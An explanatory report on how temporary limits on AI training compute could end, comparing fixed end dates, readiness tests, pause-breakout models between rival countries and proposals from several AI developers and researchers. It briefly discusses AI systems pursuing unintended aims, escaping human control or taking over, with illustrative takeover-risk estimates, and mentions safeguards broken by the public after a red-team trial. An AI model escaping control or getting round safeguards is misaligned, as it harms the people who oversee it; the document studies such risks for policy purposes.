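# When to lift temporary limits on AI compute: readiness tests, who certifies them, and how past temporary controls ended

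## Compute controls and the case for making them temporary

A compute control is a rule that limits who may obtain the chips used for advanced artificial intelligence, or how much processing power may go into training an AI model. Governments already use some of these controls, mainly to keep advanced chips from rival countries. Since about 2023, a number of researchers, and more recently some members of the US Congress, have proposed a stronger control that would limit training itself until societies can cope with what larger models could do. They most often cite the dangers of AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, cyberattacks that AI makes easier, and engineered diseases. A limit meant to last only until societies are ready needs a rule for when it ends, but supporters have written far less about that rule than about the limit itself.

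### What compute is, and why training takes so much of it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The usual unit for training is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. As a rule of thumb, this takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the figure of 10^26 that recurs in policy debates. At the speeds it reaches in practice, one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would need some 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, while 30,000 of them would need a little over three months.

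Compute appeals to regulators partly because it is easy to inspect. Thirty thousand chips fill a large building, use a great deal of electricity and come from a small number of factories, so an inspector can count them. Compute is also a key determinant of what a model can do, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which cites an estimate that the compute behind top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. The paper still calls compute an indirect proxy for risk, but prefers it to direct tests of dangerous abilities because such tests miss the failures nobody thought to look for.

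### Which controls exist at the end of 2026

Chip export rules are the strictest controls in force. The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres outside China. In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, announced a rule against such remote access (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is the capacity of roughly 760 H100s. The rule also covers remote access for training models that then go to Chinese users, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access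 To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

These rules exist to hold back China's AI developers, and the US government has loosened them for reasons unrelated to anyone's defences. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, to let approved Chinese customers buy its H200 chips. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. A bill before Congress would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

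**Reporting thresholds** require a developer to tell a regulator, or the public, about models trained with more than a set amount of compute, but don't forbid anything. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties. A 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold to determine which developers it covers.

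**Training caps** would forbid training runs above a stated number of FLOP. No country appears to have one in force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes work towards an international agreement as still in its very early stages. The closest thing in the United States is a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Neither chamber had held a hearing or a vote on it by early November. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan 2026), a column hostile to the bill, gives its terms. Every system trained with 10^25 operations or more would come under a mandatory pause, with no further training, modification or fine-tuning. A separate ban on superintelligence (AI beyond human abilities) would be permanent, but the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial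 Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The department could meet both conditions without any improvement in defences, so the pause's value as a safety measure would depend on how much the rules demanded.

**A standby ability to cut compute** would let training continue for now while governments prepare the means to stop it quickly. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that governments should build this ability before they need it, because chips become harder to trace the longer they go untracked. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI. They rate the technical readiness of tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting their use on site as "high", meaning that no technological hurdle remains. They rate controls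 inside the chip that report its location or enforce a usage limit as "low", meaning that no working prototype exists. So a government could already send inspectors to a data centre and have it switched off, but could not yet rely on chips to block an oversized run. The idea also appears in Congress, in proposals for mandatory "kill switches", which Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists among measures with some support in both parties.

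Several 2026 proposals resemble these but do not cap any single run. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would regulate how a company divides its compute, for example by reserving at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Reserving 100% for customers would amount to a pause, which the group regards as a stopgap until better rules are ready. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) works out how auditors might check such shares. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI has proposed industry-wide limits that draw on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that could change as safeguards improve.

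### The argument for buying time

The case for a temporary control has three steps.

1. A limit on compute delays the arrival of models with dangerous abilities.
2. Defenders use the delay. Researchers learn to make AI systems do what their makers intend, software companies and hospitals close the holes in their computer systems, and health agencies prepare for engineered disease.
3. Once those defences are good enough, the limit prevents little harm and still holds back useful AI, so it should go.

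The last step is why most proposals to limit AI treat the limits as temporary. Finke points out that broad restrictions forgo the benefits of the technology. Barnett and colleagues likewise want any halt to be reversible "once safety is assured".

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) explains the economics behind the first two steps. The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls every year because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Over time, more actors can therefore afford to train a model with any given ability, including a dangerous one. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train more capable models, so they usually reach a new ability some time before everyone else. Defenders can use that time to study the danger and prepare for its spread.

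A training cap delays the leading developers, as intended, but smaller developers below the cap can keep growing until they reach it. This shortens the interval between the first model with a dangerous ability and the twentieth. Defenders get more time before the ability first appears, but probably less time between then and its spread. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how much defenders can do in advance against a threat that nobody has yet been able to examine.

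Opinion divides most sharply over the second step. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. He favours slowing down but rejects a pause. If he is right, a cap also withholds tools from defenders. The AI Futures Project argues that a month of delay is worth more once AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research, and that a crude slowdown tends to add its months earlier than that. Defenders may also leave the extra time unused. A hospital that has put off replacing its old software for ten years can put it off for three more under a cap. The argument for buying time is sound only if somebody uses the time to work on defence, and a training cap on its own does not fund that work.

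### Why a fixed cap weakens by itself

Suppose every country agrees to forbid training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and everyone complies. AI still improves, because researchers find better model designs and training methods and select better data, so each operation yields more capability. If this algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after three years a run of 10^26 FLOP achieves what would have taken 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much compute at the start, or 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The unchanged limit then permits models it was meant to prevent.

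A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is close to the standard estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Over three years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 150 at the fast end of that range and about 6 at the slow end.

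| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over three years | What a run of 10^26 FLOP then matches, in FLOP at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 6-fold | 6 × 10^26 |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | about 150-fold | 1.5 × 10^28 |

The data behind the estimate end in 2023, and AI systems now do part of the research, so the current rate could be above the range. At tenfold a year, the capped run would match 10^29. A cap could also slow the rate if the best ideas come from large experiments that the cap rules out.

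A three-year cap set at the size of the largest current runs would delay AI capabilities by about 21 months (between 17 and 26 across the range in the table). This assumes that efficiency triples yearly and that training compute would otherwise keep growing at its past rate of 4.5-fold a year. Under the cap, efficiency gains alone would raise the effective scale of training 27-fold in 36 months. Without it, efficiency and compute growth together would raise effective scale about 13.5-fold a year, so developers would reach the same level in some 15 months. This arithmetic is rough, but it suggests that anyone planning a defence programme around a three-year cap should count on about two years of delay.

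A regulator can respond by lowering the cap. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the cap would have to fall from 10^26 to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years to keep the same limit on capability. It would then bind many more companies and university groups than at the start. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly, moving it whenever a model matches the previous best with less compute. Barnett and colleagues go further and consider bans on some research into algorithms, which are much harder to police than data centres because a few people can do the work on a few computers. They also treat changes after the main training run as a separate target for restriction, since a developer can improve a finished model with further training or let it compute for longer on each question.

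If factories keep making chips during a cap, the compute available for a single run could be about ninety times larger after three years than when the cap began. If the cap were then lifted all at once, a developer could use all of that compute on the first day, which is a strong reason to raise the cap in stages.

### The vocabulary of endings

Finke uses two terms for the rules that would govern those stages. A *relaxation condition* is a stated condition that loosens a control once it is met. For example, the cap might rise from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP after outside experts have spent ninety days trying and failing to make the newest models help with a biological weapon. A *termination condition* ends the control altogether, such as a treaty clause under which the cap lapses when all the signatories agree that they can control models of any size.

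The ninety-day trial is a *readiness test*, a measurable standard that a defence must meet before a control loosens. Another test might require nine out of ten power companies to fix a critical software flaw within two days of learning about it.

Tests can go wrong in two ways. A *false pass* is a finding that defences are ready when they are not. Finke describes an experiment that shows how easily this could happen. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none of them extracted harmful answers in all ten test cases. The developers then opened the system to the public, and within five days several people had done so. If a relaxation condition had rested on the paid trial alone, the cap would have been raised because of a safeguard that the public broke in less than a week. A *false fail* is a finding that defences are not ready when they are. If a safe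 system fails because the examiners' answer key contains errors, the cap stays and needlessly delays a model that could have helped to find new drugs.

A stricter test produces fewer false passes and more false fails, so the choice of standard depends on which mistake looks worse. Someone who thinks a false pass could end in human extinction will accept a great many false fails to avoid it, while someone who doubts the danger will be more concerned about the drugs that false fails keep from being developed. The main views differ on the more basic question of what should end the control. Some people would end it on a set date, and others only when defences pass a test. Still others want a limit with no planned end, or no limit at all.

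## Ending the controls on a fixed date

The simplest way to end a compute control is to write an end date into it. A two-year training cap that took effect on 1 January 2028 would lapse on 1 January 2030, regardless of what had happened in AI safety research or hospital software. A provision that ends the cap unless the legislature renews it is called a *sunset clause*.

### What a date has going for it

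Anyone can check whether a fixed end date has arrived, without access to a company's models and without relying on an examiner who could be mistaken or bribed. Readiness tests are harder to trust, as Finke's example of a false pass showed. A fixed date also makes a limit easier to accept. A company that must stop for eighteen months can tell its investors when it will start again, and it has less reason to move abroad than if the stop might last for decades.

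A fixed end date also makes legislators reconsider a rule that may no longer fit, because the rule lapses if they do nothing. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that singled out AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a leading model that cost only $6 million to train, and other developers were shifting their spending from training to the computing that a model does when it answers. Buterin thinks most regulation is too closely tailored to the time when it was drafted. A training cap has the same problem, since a fixed number of FLOP restrains developers less every year.

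An end date also limits how long whoever runs the control holds power, without anybody having to prove abuse. An agency that can refuse permission for a training run decides which companies, and perhaps which countries, get the strongest AI. Buterin worries that where attack is easier than defence, somebody can take on the role of protector and stay in power permanently. Under a sunset clause, the people who want to keep the control have to win a vote, rather than the people who want to end it. This will matter most to those who fear a permanent controller about as much as they fear the AI.

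### The 2023 letter and Buterin's soft pause

The best-known proposal for a pause that specified a number of months is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. Its signatories, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

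Six months was a minimum. The signatories also wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks would be manageable, but the letter included no way to check whether this condition had been met.

In January 2025, Buterin proposed a far deeper cut as a fallback. He would first try liability rules, which make people pay for the harm their AI does. If those proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of wartime effort can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He offers no evidence for that ratio, but much of the case for such a short pause depends on a similar one.

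To enforce the cut, each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it run only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one body would have no military ties. The signatures would apply to all chips alike, so the bodies could not shut down one company's chips and leave a rival's or an army's running. The target is 90–99% of compute rather than all of it because consumer devices would be exempt. The hardware is some way off, since Barnett and colleagues found no working prototype of a chip that enforces a usage limit.

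The effect of such a cut depends heavily on its size. If the compute behind the largest models grows 4.5-fold a year, a 90% cut takes developers back about a year and a half, and a 99% cut about three years. Algorithmic efficiency would meanwhile keep improving. If it triples each year, each operation would accomplish nine times as much after two years, which would almost offset a 90% cut but leave most of a 99% cut in place. The cut would probably also slow research, because experiments need chips.

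Buterin calls the pause a temporary stopgap because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. But his system of weekly signatures does not guarantee that the pause will end. Permission to compute expires every seven days, and the chips stay off for as long as any one of the three bodies withholds its signature. The hardware has no mechanism to turn them back on after two years. A treaty would have to oblige all three bodies to resume signing on the end date, and a body that thought the world unready could still refuse, prolonging the pause in the way a fixed date is meant to prevent.

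In March 2026, Buterin still preferred a 90–99% cut in compute over the halt on AI data centres that Senator Sanders had called for, according to Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (2026).

### Anthropic's waiting period and delay

The most recent time limits come from Anthropic. On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined possible legislation that would include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He also announced steps that Anthropic would take on its own. These measures restrict what developers do with a new model and when Anthropic begins a training run. They don't restrict the supply of compute, so Anthropic can go on buying chips and using them to serve customers.

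Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei suggests that a law covering all developers set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Developers would then know the shortest possible wait but not the longest, which removes part of the appeal of a fixed date.

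Anthropic has also put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said the delay had let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a better use of the time than most proposals for a delay can offer, though the count comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how serious the issues were.

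Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when it is satisfied. METR, a non-profit that has assessed Anthropic's models and safety practices since the autumn, could perhaps confirm the dates. The public can't, so the delay lacks the main advantage of a fixed date. The post accepts that the schedule moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

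Other critics think the 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to escape human control, and that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, the waits add up to only 6 × 14 = 84 days. But progress would continue, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, account for this using an AI Futures Project simulation of how fast AI improves once it does its own research. In that simulation, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126.

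Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By Gould and Bostock's figures, the lower end of his own legal proposal would add about a third of a year. He calls the 14 days a first small step and an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Häggström would still object that the company will wait longer only if its competitors do the same.

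### Why a longer pause is harder to police

When two rival countries pause together, each has to worry that the other will start again in secret. This worry grows as the pause goes on, so the obvious remedy for a date that is too early, setting a later one, would make it worse.

In nuclear negotiations, *breakout time* is how long a state would need, once it abandoned its limits, to produce enough material for a bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to keep it at about a year, so that other governments would have time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the idea to AI. Gan asks how long a country that secretly resumed research would need to catch up with a rival that was still pausing, and how this time changes during the pause.

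In the model, two countries stop improving their AI when the leader's systems can automate machine-learning engineering. The follower is six months behind. Both continue safety research and keep adding chips, so installed compute doubles every six months. Extra compute has diminishing returns in research, so research capacity doubles only once a year.

If the follower cheats on the first day, it advances partly through its own research and partly through ideas that spread from the leader, which close about a tenth of the gap each month. At first the leader's ideas account for 81% of the follower's progress, but there is less to copy as the gap narrows, and the follower needs twelve months to make up its six-month lag. Those twelve months are the response window, in which the leader can discover the breakout and restart before it loses its lead. A follower that cheats after two years of pausing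 starts from the same capability but has four times the research capacity, so it catches up in 5.74 months.

Inspectors therefore have to find a breakout faster. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors would detect a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they miss it for a whole window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Cheating then pays 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) on average. This is no better than complying if

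*mw* ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383,

which amounts to a 32% chance of detection within the window. When the window halves, the monitoring has to double.

Monitoring at level *m* costs each country 27 × *m*. Complying is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so it will accept a level of at most 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056. That much monitoring deters a breakout only while the window is at least 6.89 months long, and the window becomes shorter than that in month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost each country more than the agreement is worth to it.

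| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Cost to each country, against a gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

Cooperation lasts longer, through month 25.5, if the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does and inspectors verify this. Complying is then safer and so more attractive. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation through month 31.8. The model does not apply beyond that point, because Gan's pause ends after 36 months and a breakout begun after that point could not catch up before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the first day.

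All these dates are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control, on which the payoffs are based. The six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. The lag at least looks reasonable, since ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States. Changing the inputs can change the date substantially. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation ends in month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

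In the model, being overtaken during the pause is also a serious loss in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses the top human experts, in month 39.6. A government that cared only about building such AI first would have little to fear from that breakout, but one that expected its rival to use a temporary lead, for example in a military crisis, would have a lot to fear.

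The direction of the result is more robust than any of the dates, and it partly favours a fixed end. On the original inputs, a breakout begun in month 18.9 needs another 6.89 months to succeed, so a pause due to end by month 25 would be over before a late cheat could catch up. This ignores any advantage the cheat gains from being closer at the restart. An open-ended pause has no final period in which cheating would start too late to succeed. A five-year pause is much harder to sustain. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or a limit on the chips themselves. Growing compute shortens the window, so a control on chip supply would slow the whole process in a way that a ban on research does not.

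### What happens on the last day

If the controls end on a fixed date, developers know exactly when to be ready. They can order chips, secure electricity and try out designs in small runs, so that the roughly ninety-fold jump in compute after a three-year cap comes on the first day. A fixed date may also encourage stockpiling, because banks will lend more readily against chips that become fully usable on a known day than against chips whose full use depends on a test result. Legislators could spread out the jump by raising the cap in steps on stated dates, but each increase would still take effect whether or not anyone was ready for it. Buterin's soft pause should discourage stockpiling more than a training cap would, because chips that cannot run at all earn their owners nothing during the pause.

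The more serious problem is that defenders may not use the time. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone lowers this to 29% if the compute freed from research on more capable AI goes to safety research, but only to 71% if the leader also stops safety work and gives all its compute to customers. These figures are illustrative, like the rest, but a fixed end date would lift the controls on the same day in both cases, whether or not the leader had done the safety research.

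Legislators also have to set the date at the start, when they know least about how long the work will take. Amodei has suggested that a year or two would help greatly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the AI Futures Project thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. It does not expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. If the AI Futures Project is right, a two-year cap would expire before most of the work was done.

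Supporters of a fixed date can reply that a sunset clause lets the legislature renew the cap if defences are still weak, and the cap lapses if nobody can make the case for keeping it. This answers much of the objection within one country, although legislatures have sometimes renewed expiring powers with little debate. But the possibility of renewal weakens the promise to developers, who no longer know when the limit will end. They may stockpile anyway, and they will lobby before the vote.

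Renewal is harder between countries because each has to agree. In Gan's example, complying in month 18 is worth 1.04 to each country after monitoring costs, against 1.00 for racing, so a proposal to extend the pause would narrowly pass. By month 24 complying is worth only 0.70, and both governments would vote to let the pause lapse, even if their safety researchers wanted another year. Gan does not model repeated renewals but notes that they could make cooperation easier, since a country that expects to need its rival's consent again has more reason to comply. Whoever votes will still want to know whether the defences have improved since the last vote, which requires a way to measure them.

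## Ending the controls when a readiness test is passed

Many people who want to limit AI would write a test of defences into the rule. The cap would stay until the defences passed, however long that took.

### Why the reason for a control should decide when it ends

Governments would impose a training cap because they fear what larger models could do, so the cap serves its purpose only until defences remove most of that danger. A cap with a fixed end date may end too late or too early. Suppose a cap is set for three years, and after eight months researchers find a dependable way to align AI models, meaning to make them pursue the aims their makers intend. The other 28 months would hold back new medicines and protect hardly anybody. If researchers still have no such method after three years, the cap would lapse anyway. A good readiness test would end the cap early in the first case and keep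 it in place in the second.

Unlike a fixed date, a readiness test also gives developers a reason to work on defence, because nobody can train larger models until that research succeeds. The incentive is weaker when the same cap applies to everyone, because each company would rather let a competitor pay for the research needed to raise it.

But a cap limits what researchers can learn, because an alignment method that works on today's models may fail on much larger ones that nobody is allowed to build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 for a similar reason. Models then could not deceive or act on their own coherently, so he compares research on their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. But by 2032, the models of 2026 might seem as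 uninformative as those of 2023 seem to him now. If so, a regulator could learn little about large models from a test passed on small ones.

### What the main proposals would measure

Five sets of proposals published since October 2025 specify what kind of evidence should allow AI development to continue. Only the AI Futures Project gives a number for it, and only as an example.

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. They want a ban on developing superintelligence to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and keep control of the result, and until the public strongly supports the work. Both conditions depend on opinion, but the signatories did not specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or how to measure public support. These choices could decide whether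 the ban ends. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If "broad consensus" required nine in ten researchers to put the chance below 10%, the test would have failed then, since only about six in ten did.

Both the Statement's wording and the survey appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 that recurs in other proposals, and require official approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24, would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt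 could last for decades. Finke quotes three of their conditions for ending it: an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), "strong misuse and proliferation controls", and a single AI development project under global monitoring. An inspector could confirm that the project existed, but "strong" and "established" have no stated measure, so two governments could read the same evidence and disagree about whether the halt should end.

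The AI Futures Project proposes regulating companies by the risk their work poses. Each company would make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its systems are acceptably safe in a stated setting. Several outside assessors with the same access as an employee would then estimate the chance that the company's work over a set future period causes an irreversible catastrophe, and a regulator would average their estimates. A company below the permitted level could keep making its models more capable, while one above it would have to slow down or make its work safer, for example by choosing a training method that needs ten times the compute but leaves the model's reasoning readable. The AI Futures Project prefers this to a limit on compute because the pace of progress is only a rough proxy for risk.

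In the group's example, the limit is about a 1% risk of AI takeover per company per month. The group assumes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming the top human experts at almost everything. It estimates the chance of a takeover at 75% if nobody slows down, and at around 40% if the US uses safety cases while staying ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^54, or 42%, which is close to the 40% target. But the regime is meant to lengthen this period. Over 36 months at the same monthly limit, the total would be 1 − 0.99^108, or 66%. To keep it at 40%, each company would have to stay below roughly 0.5% a month. A monthly limit therefore means little until someone also sets how long the dangerous period may last, or how much total risk the world will accept.

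Even a 1% risk is very high by the standards of other industries. The group notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group also doesn't specify which event the assessors should predict. They could count a takeover as having happened when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only once a billion people are dead, by which time governments may have lost the power to intervene. METR's existing risk reports on AI companies contain no numerical estimates. Plan A would use the same method with more time to set it up, but the American and Chinese governments would both have to accept the assessors.

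Amodei's September proposal applies to individual models. NDTV Profit describes a system of checkpoints in which a model that reaches a defined level of capability may not advance further or go on sale until its developer has evidence of specific safety properties. Amodei prefers this to limits on training compute, which he considers easier to get around than assessments of a model's behaviour. His November essay keeps the idea. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models and let the government block unsafe ones. Legislators would still have to choose the capability levels, safety properties and evidence required. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require, but does not know how to specify one that a determined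 company would find difficult to game.

In the newest proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Altman wrote that the limit could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as people become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models do.

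OpenAI would set the thresholds mostly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the actual next words an average probability (geometric mean) of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a threshold while its model became much better at solving problems. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would verify it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Altman calls it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

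Amodei and OpenAI would both let training continue until a model reaches a threshold, and then ask for evidence. Scher and colleagues would stop large training runs first and wait for the evidence. The difference matters most if the evidence never arrives, because AI will have advanced to the threshold under the first approach but stayed near its starting point under the second.

### How Finke compares the possible conditions

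Finke's 2026 paper on international agreements has the fullest discussion of exit conditions. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a training cap, that some smaller AI powers have not, and that the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips. Any signatory can therefore leave, though this would do some damage to its reputation. Finke judges each possible exit condition by four standards.

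- **Accuracy** is how well the condition tracks whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies are trying to get it declared met and opponents of AI are trying to prevent that.
- **Verifiability** is whether everyone can tell when the condition has been met, from evidence that all the signatories trust.
- **Preservation of sovereignty** is whether a government that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out. A country without one is more likely to cheat.
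- **Precedent** is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

The paper then grades seven types of condition.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
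| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit expires | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events let a country withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A later agreement sets the condition | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No type of condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Finke thinks governments that feared AI as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war would put accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Improved defences rank highest by those priorities. Governments that trusted each other less, or feared AI less, might well prefer a condition that nobody could dispute.

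The grades are one researcher's judgement, and a few look generous. An absence of incidents gets a medium for accuracy, but the paper calls it weak evidence, because models below the cap may behave well even if larger ones would not. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose. Improved defences get a medium for verifiability, although Finke says that establishing whether defences have improved is an open problem. A global project is easy to verify, but if the agreement names a country that must take part, that country can keep the cap in force by staying out.

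Finke sketches several ways to judge whether defences have improved. A council of experts could compare the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. This addresses the main concern, but a government worried mainly about unemployment, or more willing to take risks than the council, might reject the answer. The council could instead work through a list of unsolved technical problems. Success would be easier to recognise, but the list might omit the problem that later causes harm.

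A readiness test might require a mathematical proof that an AI system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, or a full account of a model's behaviour in terms of concepts that people can understand. Many AI developers treat such a proof as out of reach, so a cap that depended on it might never end. The test might also require a government to publish its plans for sudden job losses and for its conduct towards other countries once advanced AI exists. The government could do that in a few months, but a published plan is weak evidence that the country could carry it out.

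### Agreeing on the test later

Finke looked for precedents in nine treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave early. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear weapons, was to last 15 years, with a possible five-year extension. Either side could withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause.

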